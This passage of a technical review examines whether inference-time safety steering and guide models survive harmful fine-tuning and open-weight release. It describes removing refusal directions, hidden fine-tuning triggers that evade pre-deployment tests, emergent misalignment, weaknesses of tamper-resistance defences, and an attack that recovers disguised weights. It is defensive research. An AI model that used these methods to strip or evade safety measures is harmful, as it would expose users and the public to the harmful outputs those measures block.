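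Putting the vector in the weights also exposes it to later training. Suppose the vector lowers the logit of "Sure" by 6 relative to that of "Sorry". A hostile customer trains the model to comply and stops when "Sure" leads by 4, which makes it about 55 times as likely as "Sorry". If the vector keeps the same effect throughout, the results are:

| When the vector is present | Lead of "Sure" at the end of training | Lead when the model answers |
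|---|---|---|
| Only at inference | 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| In the weights, before training starts | 4 | 4 |
| Only at inference, after longer training | 10 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

When the vector is already in the weights, the loss on compliant answers stays high until training has outweighed the vector. When the operator adds it only at inference, the training loss doesn't reflect it, so training can stop too early to overcome it. This is an advantage of inference-time steering, but the last row shows that a customer who trains for longer can still overcome the vector without knowing that it exists.

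In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) measured how well steering built into a model's weights survives fine-tuning, though they used it to remove refusals. They projected the refusal direction out of five chat models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights on ordinary instruction data, in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. On average, the models refused 90% of harmful requests before the edit, 6% after it, and 61% after fine-tuning. The edit lost 69% of its effect, even though nobody had chosen the data to undo it. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning and different data, it lost only 2%.

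Fine-tuning restored the refusals, although in every run it reversed less than 1% of the edit to the weights. An auditor who checked only the weights would have found the edit in place and might have wrongly concluded that it still worked. Glass and colleagues suspect that the models developed another way of producing refusals, which steering along the original direction would not suppress, but they did not test this. If they are right, a vector that an operator adds at inference could also stop working after fine-tuning, even though the vector itself has not changed.

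The 69% figure may not apply to an edit that adds refusals. The models had already learned to refuse before the edit, which could have made refusals unusually easy to restore. But an attacker could use training data in which every example opposes the safety edit, instead of one in a thousand. Results also varied between models. After fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the edit's effect, while SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, refused as often as it had before the edit.

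Glass and colleagues recommend steering at inference where possible, because the operator can recompute the vector after each round of fine-tuning. A provider could get much the same benefit from SPECTRA by applying it after every customer's training run. If it were applied beforehand, training on the customer's data could counteract it.

### Steering models that learned to misbehave

Most research on steering after harmful fine-tuning concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code, also misbehaves on unrelated questions. The model may give a harmful answer to an innocent question, which is a different fault from complying with a harmful request. But experiments on emergent misalignment still test whether intervening on activations can control a model trained to behave badly.

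*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) found the relevant directions before any harmful training. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, or *subspace*, that represents a reckless persona. Adding it to the original model's activations made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

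A model that had already learned to give bad advice through fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Removing the same subspace from it at inference eliminated 36.0% of those answers (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%), so roughly 18% of its answers would still be misaligned. Removing a random subspace made almost no difference. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining misaligned answers came through other directions or whether removal at inference is a weak intervention.

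Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace throughout fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers. It also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Losing that ability matters little to a provider, but it means the intervention did not separate general misbehaviour from the narrow task. A model given benign fine-tuning kept its full score under the same intervention.

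Subtracting a vector during training can instead make misalignment worse. Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the training process compensating for the steering, much as it would for a vector already in the weights.

Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the misalignment out of the weights after training, and none worked. In one test, adding the persona back at inference brought on the misbehaviour at the same strength as in the unedited model. These failures are only limited evidence for intervening at inference instead. The edits targeted weight directions that had little to do with what fine-tuning had changed, and one removed only 0.3% of the total change, so a better-aimed edit might succeed.

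An experiment in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to using a safety-trained guide. Researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on harmful data and computed the average difference between its activations and those of the original model. Subtracting this difference at inference moderately reduced misalignment. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 benign examples reduced it more, and a provider could do that too.

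One vector might work on every misaligned model if their misalignment directions were similar enough. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different bad datasets developed very similar directions. Nadaf found the same for three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a random baseline. Misaligned models may also share some internal mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three harmful fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had three of their five highest-ranked attention heads in common.

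But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the similarity depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity between the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Nadaf's three models were all trained on advice, so the two sets of results are consistent.

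Using the wrong direction did real harm. Li and colleagues trained the Olmo model on bad medical advice and measured the share of its answers that were both coherent and misaligned:

| Direction removed at inference | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

A hosting provider should therefore test a vector on each altered model, because one that corrected one harmful fine-tune may not correct another. The study did not measure how removing the directions affected the model's general ability. It also provides little evidence about refusal vectors, because those come from a safety-trained model and the study's vectors came from another misaligned model.

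### Evidence that steering may fail

In principle, an operator could respond to a stubborn target by steering harder, but the model may stop working first. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and on ranked pairs of answers. They then steered each model along its own refusal direction. The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B versions' scores on 200 MMLU questions:

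| Steering strength | Example answers | Answers with reasoning | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Random guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, so the models had almost stopped giving usable answers at a strength of 10. The Gemma-2-9B versions, however, kept nearly the same scores throughout. Steering also made them safer, though the size of the effect depended on their training. At a strength of 20 and with the more effective set of layers, steering lowered the ASR on WildJailbreak by 18.8 points in the version trained on reasoning and by 8 points in the version trained on example answers.

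The three ways of training also produced different refusal directions in the same base model, with the reasoning version furthest from the other two. A vector from a guide may therefore suit some targets better than others, even when they share a base model. A gate like InferAligner's limits the damage, but if it opens by mistake on a harmless question, the user could get a nonsensical answer instead of a cautious one.

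Models that reason before they answer pose a further problem. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. The results depended on what happened to its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before the answer:

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
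|---|---|---|
| Yes | The original one, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning seems to have counteracted the steering, while reasoning written under steering reinforced it. Yang and colleagues did not steer towards refusal, but if an adversary trained a model to reason its way to compliance, a refusal vector might likewise have little effect unless the operator steered the reasoning as well as the answer. Methods that mix probabilities only for the first few tokens would have a related problem, because those tokens would be part of the chain of thought. The evidence comes from one small model, but most steering experiments have used models that don't reason at length.

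A more general objection is that safety may not have directions of its own. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics and on harmful answers. From each new weight change, they kept only the part that lay along those directions. Compared with keeping an equally large random part, this made the mathematics training more useful but also made the harmful training more harmful.

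They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, and removed the part of the resulting change that lay along those directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate and reduced mathematical ability less. In a separate test, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lay in largely overlapping regions.

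These results are a serious problem for methods that try to filter harm out of a weight update, but less of a problem for steering, which doesn't need a direction that represents only safety. InferAligner uses only a difference of averages, and two groups of prompts can vary along all the same directions and still have different averages along one of them. Lee and colleagues' classifiers also separated harmful from harmless prompts well, even in base models. But the overlap makes side effects more likely, and could help explain why strong steering damaged the Llama models' general ability.

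### Three different tests

Developers who report that a defence survives fine-tuning may have tested it in any of three ways. In *benign fine-tuning*, someone trains the target for an ordinary purpose and accidentally damages its safety. In *harmful fine-tuning that ignores the guidance*, an adversary trains the target to comply with harmful requests but doesn't try to defeat the defence, perhaps because they don't know it exists. In *harmful fine-tuning aimed at the guidance*, the adversary chooses the data or the training method to stop the guidance working. Only the third test directly addresses premise 5.

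The table shows the most demanding training that the target models had undergone in experiments on each method:

| Training of the target model | Methods |
|---|---|
| Safety training only | AlphaSteer, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
| Benign fine-tuning | InferAligner, ALIGNBEAM, HyperSafe, SPECTRA |
| "Uncensored" instruction training, without refusals | SafeDecoding |
| Harmful fine-tuning that ignores the guidance | PTST, the secret trigger, MetaDefense, removal of Nadaf's persona subspace |

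Methods with a separate guide have generally been tested under easier conditions. PTST, the secret trigger and MetaDefense have all been tested against hostile customers, but they rely on responses stored in the weights that the customer trains. InferAligner and ALIGNBEAM fit premise 1 much better, but their published results come from base models and models with benign fine-tuning, such as LLaVA. SafeDecoding's weak results on Dolphin suggest that guidance may fail on an altered model, though the guide in that test was itself made from Dolphin.

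Researchers could fill this gap with little effort, since fine-tuning on a few harmful examples is enough to remove many of a chat model's refusals. They could run InferAligner or ALIGNBEAM on a model altered this way, then repeat the test after more training to see whether the protection declines gradually or fails all at once. For InferAligner, they would need to report separately how often the gate opened and how often the model then refused. Otherwise, a high ASR could mean either that the detector failed to flag the requests or that the vector no longer had any effect.

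Even a perfect score on that test would not settle premise 5. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning does not specifically train a model to resist a refusal vector. An adversary who knows about the vector has a reason to train for that resistance, and Glass and colleagues cite two defences that use training to protect models from steering in the opposite direction, away from refusal. Researchers have also published attacks on activation-based defences, so good results against an adversary who ignores the guidance are weak evidence about one who targets it.

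Some developers acknowledge that they have not settled whether an altered model still follows the guidance. The SPECTRA developers think a sufficiently adaptive attack could probably get past their method. They optimised GCG's strings against the repaired models, which adapts the prompt to the defence but does not change the weights. Chua and colleagues exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the threats HARC is meant to resist.

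Mixing has one clear advantage over steering. With greedy decoding and enough weight on the guide, no fine-tuning of the target can override the guide's output at a mixed step. Steering has no such guarantee, because the adversary can keep increasing the target's preference for complying, while the operator can increase the vector's strength only until the answers deteriorate. In Nguyen and colleagues' Llama models, the answers deteriorated quickly as the strength increased.

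A hosting provider could test premise 5 before launching a service. It could describe the defence to a team of testers, give them the same upload access as a customer, and let them submit several rounds of training data. To interpret the results, it would need to measure each model's ASR with and without the guidance, along with over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks. Ordinary performance matters because an attack that gets past the guidance only by making the model incoherent is of little use to an adversary.

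## Who runs the model: hosted fine-tuning and released weights

Premise 2, that the guidance runs on every request, depends on who controls the software that generates the answers. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider controls it and can apply any of the methods described so far to a customer's model. Someone who downloads released weights runs their own software and can leave the guidance out without fine-tuning the model.

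### What providers do with customers' models

OpenAI and Microsoft both publicly describe how they check fine-tuned models. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, illicit advice and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

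Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, describes two checks. Microsoft scans the customer's data before training, then tests the fine-tuned model by simulating conversations with it. Both checks screen for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and customers cannot change the thresholds. A politely written malware tutorial doesn't obviously belong to any of those four categories, though it would fall under OpenAI's "illicit" category.

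All of this happens before the model answers its first user, whereas premise 2 is about what happens on each request. Microsoft filters both prompts and answers on its Azure service and blocks those that exceed a severity threshold. Those filters are configurable, so a customer who is the adversary may be able to weaken them.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers that rate the risk of each request to GPT-5 and later models. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning, and loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, customers could still fine-tune only GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini in August 2026. These models are all older than GPT-5, so the classifiers may not cover any fine-tuned models.

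Both companies describe classifiers and tests as their safeguards, and neither mentions steering activations or mixing in a guide's probabilities. This is only weak evidence that they don't use these methods, since providers don't have to publish their defences and have some reason not to. But classifiers are the obvious choice for a company with many customers, because a text classifier works unchanged on every fine-tuned model. A steering vector or gate may need refitting after each training run, and ALIGNBEAM slows down every answer.

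OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped admitting new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will shut down with their base models, which for GPT-4.1 is on 14 January 2027. Microsoft gave its existing customers longer, saying that GPT-4o training would continue until at least the end of September 2026 and that the resulting models would run until 31 March 2027. OpenAI doesn't give safety as the reason, but the closure removes one of the main places where a provider could have tried inference-time guidance against hostile customers.

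### Why testing the model once is not enough

A test before deployment can catch a customer who trains a model to comply with everything, but it is much less likely to catch one who hides the change, as Qi and colleagues did with a trigger of three nonsense words. When a model fails, both companies tell the customer which categories caused the problem, which helps honest customers fix their data but also helps dishonest ones disguise it better.

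Scanning the training data can also miss attacks, as Qi and colleagues' "obedient agent" examples showed. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) reports that basic content moderation detected none of eight published attacks. It proposes using an auditing agent, an AI system that examines the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, then gives the job a risk score. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits of those attacks and of five benign models, and found that the agent could detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. An agent that can question both versions of a model has a better chance of detecting a backdoor than a fixed set of test prompts, but it would still have to find the trigger or some other sign of the backdoor.

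Guidance on every request has an advantage here because it also runs when a user eventually types the trigger. A guide model that the customer never trained would presumably process the trigger as three meaningless words after a harmful question and refuse. A filter on answers would check the harmful text that the trigger produced. Neither requires advance knowledge of the trigger. An activation gate is less reliable, because the customer's training could have changed the activations for exactly these prompts.

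OpenAI lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from a model they have already fine-tuned, so a provider that used a gate might have to refit it several times for one customer. The provider also has to keep the weights to itself, because customers who can download the finished model can run it without the guidance. Premise 2 then fails, as it does for released weights.

A provider controls the training as well, and can use that control to make the guidance's job easier. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, store the original model's final-layer activations on a few harmful prompts, then add a penalty to the customer's training loss whenever the activations move:

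L = L_task + λ · average of ‖h(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖²

Here x′ is a stored prompt, h is its activations in the model being trained, and h_ref is its activations in the original model. The activations at this point determine the probabilities of the next token, so keeping h close to h_ref should also preserve the opening of the refusal.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four ordinary tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. After ordinary training, an average of 70.7% of the model's answers to harmful prompts were harmful. The penalty, which used eight stored prompts, reduced this to 5.7%. With the rewritten loss from Qi, Panda and colleagues, which protects the first few tokens of the answer, it was 25.1%. Performance on the customers' tasks was nearly the same with the penalty (78.2%) as without it (78.1%).

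This result against hostile data is better than most inference-time methods achieve, and the method adds no overhead when the model answers users. The two approaches could also work together. If training leaves the activations for harmful prompts roughly unchanged, a detector that reads them from the final layer is more likely to keep working. However, an adversary with the weights would train without the penalty.

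### Leaving the guidance out

The best-known precedent is the safety filter included in the software that accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion when Stability AI released its weights in 2022. After the model made an image, a separate network compared it with a stored list of unwanted concepts, and the software returned a black image if the match was too close. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operated and found that it aimed to block sexual content but ignored violence and gore.

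The filter satisfied premise 1 completely, since nobody could weaken it by fine-tuning the image generator. But the generator worked without the filter, and people ran both on their own computers, so anyone who didn't want the filter could leave it out. Users could do the same with a steering vector, guide model or side network that a developer published alongside a language model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, call external guardrails "extremely difficult to enforce" once users have full access to the weights. Against an adversary who runs the model by itself, enforcement would be closer to impossible, unless something forces the guidance to run.

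Inference-time protection is therefore weaker than ordinary safety training when the weights are released, because it is absent unless whoever runs the model adds it. Refusals trained into the weights are easy to remove, but everyone who runs the model unchanged keeps them. The medical model from the InferAligner experiments, for example, had no safety training of its own. If a developer released it, anyone who loaded the weights into standard software would run it without the steering, including hospitals with no wish to remove that protection. A developer who plans to release a model should therefore train it to refuse, even if the developer's own service also uses inference-time guidance.

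The guidance can still protect people who use the model through someone else's product. A company that downloads the weights and builds a chatbot can attach a guide that the chatbot's users can't switch off. Premise 2 then holds for those users, but not for the company.

OpenAI took much the same view when it released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. It warned in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals or to make them better at causing harm, and that OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access afterwards. It also told developers that they might need to add their own protections to match those in OpenAI's products.

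To test how dangerous the larger model could become, OpenAI then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It concluded that the result still fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework. OpenAI was evaluating whether the model would be acceptable without its refusals, which seems to be the right test for any release whose safeguards the user can remove. The risk of releasing a model without safeguards will be harder to accept as open-weight models become more capable.

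### Training that resists fine-tuning

If the guidance can't travel with released weights, the developer can try to make the refusals inside them harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented an influential method called TAR. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard, then repeatedly simulates an attack on a copy of the model and adjusts the original so that the attack works less well. The training minimises

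λ₁ · average over attacks of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L_ability(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is what they become after the simulated fine-tuning. The second term keeps the model useful.

In an early version of this training, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss high. The model learned to raise the loss only for the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions worked better and eventually impeded the attacker throughout the simulated run.

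Their threat model gives the adversary unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They assume that nobody would use a significant fraction of the compute needed to pretrain the model, since an adversary with that much could train a new one. That upper limit is reasonable, but an adversary could fine-tune for many more than 500 steps and still stay well below it.

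Zloczower and colleagues explored a small part of it in May 2026. Their attacks ran for 3,375 steps and made every defended model more harmful. Their survey divides fifteen defences into two strategies. *Anchoring* tries to stop the model from learning to give harmful answers. *Self-destruction* lets the model learn them but tries to ruin its general ability in the process, so that it is useless to the attacker. Every defence is designed for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated run, and the attacker can go beyond that limit.

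They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, and general ability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. These are some of the results at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peaks at 0.363, ends at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
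| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine, an anchoring defence, failed outright on Llama-2, because the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make the model self-destruct, but with it Zephyr lost only a modest amount of ability. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

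The exception was VAA on Zephyr, which stayed below 0.07 at all three learning rates. VAA trains the model to keep refusing when its weights change slightly, with extra attention to the examples on which it does worst. But before any attack, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 for general ability, against 0.664 without the defense, a loss few developers would accept. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the protection would survive a longer attack. They ran each combination only once, with one dataset.

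TAR was not among the six defences they tested, but it has done badly elsewhere. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes as minor as a new random seed or a different training program overturned conclusions about it. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning all of its weights on harmful data. The ASR on AdvBench was then 91.2% with TAR and 56.0% for a baseline that had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

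Their own method, PATCHER, tries to prepare for longer attacks. It simulates a long run of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change in the weights as a vector δ, and trains the model to give safe answers both with and without that change:

L = α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

Simulating a long attack takes a lot of compute, so PATCHER uses each δ for many training steps before computing a new one. This lowered the ASR from 56.0% to 18.2% in the test where TAR did badly. When the attacker used a different harmful dataset, however, PATCHER lowered it only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Longer simulated attacks clearly help, but the defender has to guess how the attacker will train, and some guesses evidently give little protection against other attacks.

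Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest why no defence has blocked every way of restoring harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. They trained a model on harmful examples while penalising distance from its original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 73%, although that distance barely changed. They then restricted each weight update to a single direction, chosen at random and fixed in advance, so that training could change only how that direction was used. Harmful behaviour returned in every trial. If almost any direction works, a defence that blocks the known directions still leaves many others that an attacker could use.

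Li and colleagues' gradient sealing, from September 2026, tries to reduce the gradients available to later training. Many units in a language model pass on almost no signal when their input is strongly negative, and almost no gradient flows back through them either. The method trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material to find the units that respond most. Then it adjusts the model to be released so that such material gives those units strongly negative inputs.

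The aim is to stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, rather than to preserve its refusals. Li and colleagues report that sealed models resisted better than models treated with earlier knowledge-removal methods. However, their mathematical bound covers only one small training step, and an attacker can take thousands. As a whole, the 2026 results don't justify relying on such training, but they give a developer some reason to use it, because it can make an attack slower or more expensive.

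### Withholding part of the model

The other option is to make the model unusable without the guidance. The simplest way is to withhold part of the model. For example, a developer could publish the first 30 layers of a 32-layer model and keep the last two on its own servers. The user's computer would run the first 30 layers and send the activations to the developer, who would run the last two, apply the guidance and return a token. The user could not leave the guidance out, because the published layers do not produce a next-token distribution.

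SLIP, a 2024 proposal, splits models in a similar way. It keeps the most sensitive part of the weights on a secure machine and runs the rest on a cheaper, less secure one. The split is meant to prevent theft of the developer's model, so we can't tell from SLIP whether it would also keep a safeguard in place.

The scheme's safety depends on an adversary being unable to replace the missing layers, which is doubtful when only a few are missing. An adversary with 30 working layers could train two new ones on ordinary text, probably for a tiny fraction of the cost of the original model. The new layers would not have to match the developer's exactly. Keeping back more layers makes this harder, but it also moves more of the computation to the developer's servers, and eventually the arrangement becomes ordinary hosting.

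This kind of release is also inconvenient for honest users. The software has to contact the developer for every token, so a delay of 50 milliseconds each time would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. The model would not run offline, and the activations sent to the developer may reveal what the prompt was about. Users would therefore lose privacy and independence, which are two of the main reasons people want released weights.

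### Secure weight release

A more ambitious idea is to publish all of the weights in a disguised form that people can run but not easily change, as TaylorMLP does. In each layer of a language model, a block called the MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, passes the result through a curved function and multiplies it by a second matrix. TaylorMLP replaces the second matrix and the offsets with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the curve. The disguised model gives nearly the same answers but runs up to eight times slower. TaylorMLP's developers claimed that fine-tuning the disguised model was infeasible.

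Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered the original weights. For each hidden weight w, TaylorMLP publishes several numbers of the form

Θₙ = w · f⁽ⁿ⁾(u) / n!

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of the curve and u is a hidden offset plus a published constant. Dividing one of these numbers by another cancels w and leaves an equation in u alone.

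Suppose, for example, that f(u) = u³, w = 0.5 and u = 2. The first derivative is 3u² = 12, so Θ₁ = 0.5 × 12 = 6. The second derivative is 6u = 12, so Θ₂ = 0.5 × 12 / 2 = 3. The attacker sees only the 6 and the 3. For this curve, Θ₁/Θ₂ always equals u, so the attacker can calculate that u = 6/3 = 2 and w = 6/12 = 0.5. Real models use more complicated curves, so the attacker solves the equation numerically.

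The attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the disguised weights to within 1% of their true values on six models with up to 13 billion parameters. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on a computer without a graphics processor and cost an estimated $0.22. An adversary could then fine-tune the recovered weights in the usual way.

This breaks one scheme but doesn't show that all such schemes must fail. Yang and colleagues want future designers to state exactly what an attacker should be unable to do and to prove it from accepted assumptions, as cryptographers do. They define three goals: an attacker must not be able to recover the weights, run the model faster than the developer intended, or tell which of two original models a released version came from.

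None of those goals would force users to apply guidance. A developer could hide the weights perfectly and still publish a model that outputs the next-token distribution, which users could sample from without consulting a guide. To prevent this, the developer would have to build the guidance into the disguised computation. Even then, an adversary could train a copy on the model's answers. Yang and colleagues allow for such copying in one of their definitions, since an attacker with enough time could train a more efficient model from the released one. A copy trained only on guided answers would learn the refusals too, but the adversary could fine-tune those away.

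Cryptography can already keep weights secret during a calculation. The protocols that Yang and colleagues describe rest on standard security assumptions and keep each side's data hidden from the other, but they are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, too slow for a chatbot. A disguised model would count as released only in a limited sense. Anyone could download and run it, but they could not inspect it or adapt it to their own purposes, and those abilities are much of what people mean by open weights.

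### Trusted hardware

Some processors contain a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, which is a protected area whose code and data the rest of the computer can't read or alter. A developer could encrypt the model so that only an enclave could decrypt it, and have the enclave run the target and the guide together. The computer's owner would send a prompt and get a guided answer without ever having the weights in usable form.

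The protection then depends entirely on the enclave withstanding attacks by its owner. PARDEF, the method in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026), relies heavily on the same assumption to protect a model against people who tamper with its stored weights. It shuffles and rescales the model's internal channels according to a secret key kept in the enclave, so that an attacker can't easily tell which weights matter most. It also stores the weights in an error-correcting code that can repair some kinds of damage. In tests on image classifiers, tampering succeeded less often than with earlier defences, and the models remained accurate.

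PARDEF addresses a different danger, in which an outsider corrupts a file and the machine's owner wants the model to stay intact. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't interfere with the platform while the model runs. They also exclude side channels, such as timing or power use, that can leak secrets, and physical attacks on the enclave. An adversary who owns the computer can try all of these. PARDEF also keeps only its secrets in the enclave. The transformed weights stay outside and still form a complete working model, so their owner could run or fine-tune them without any guidance.

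Making guidance compulsory would require the enclave to have far more protected memory. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter target needs 16 gigabytes and a 3-billion-parameter guide needs another 6. The developer would also have to decide what customers may train. If the enclave accepted fine-tuning data, a hostile customer could attack premises 3 to 5 just as in hosted fine-tuning, but without a provider watching the requests. If it did not, customers could run the model on site but not modify it.

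That could suit a bank or hospital that wants to keep its data on site, and the developer could reasonably claim that the guidance runs on every request unless someone breaks the hardware's protection. It would not be a release of weights in the ordinary sense. An adversary who couldn't break the protection could instead download a different model without it.
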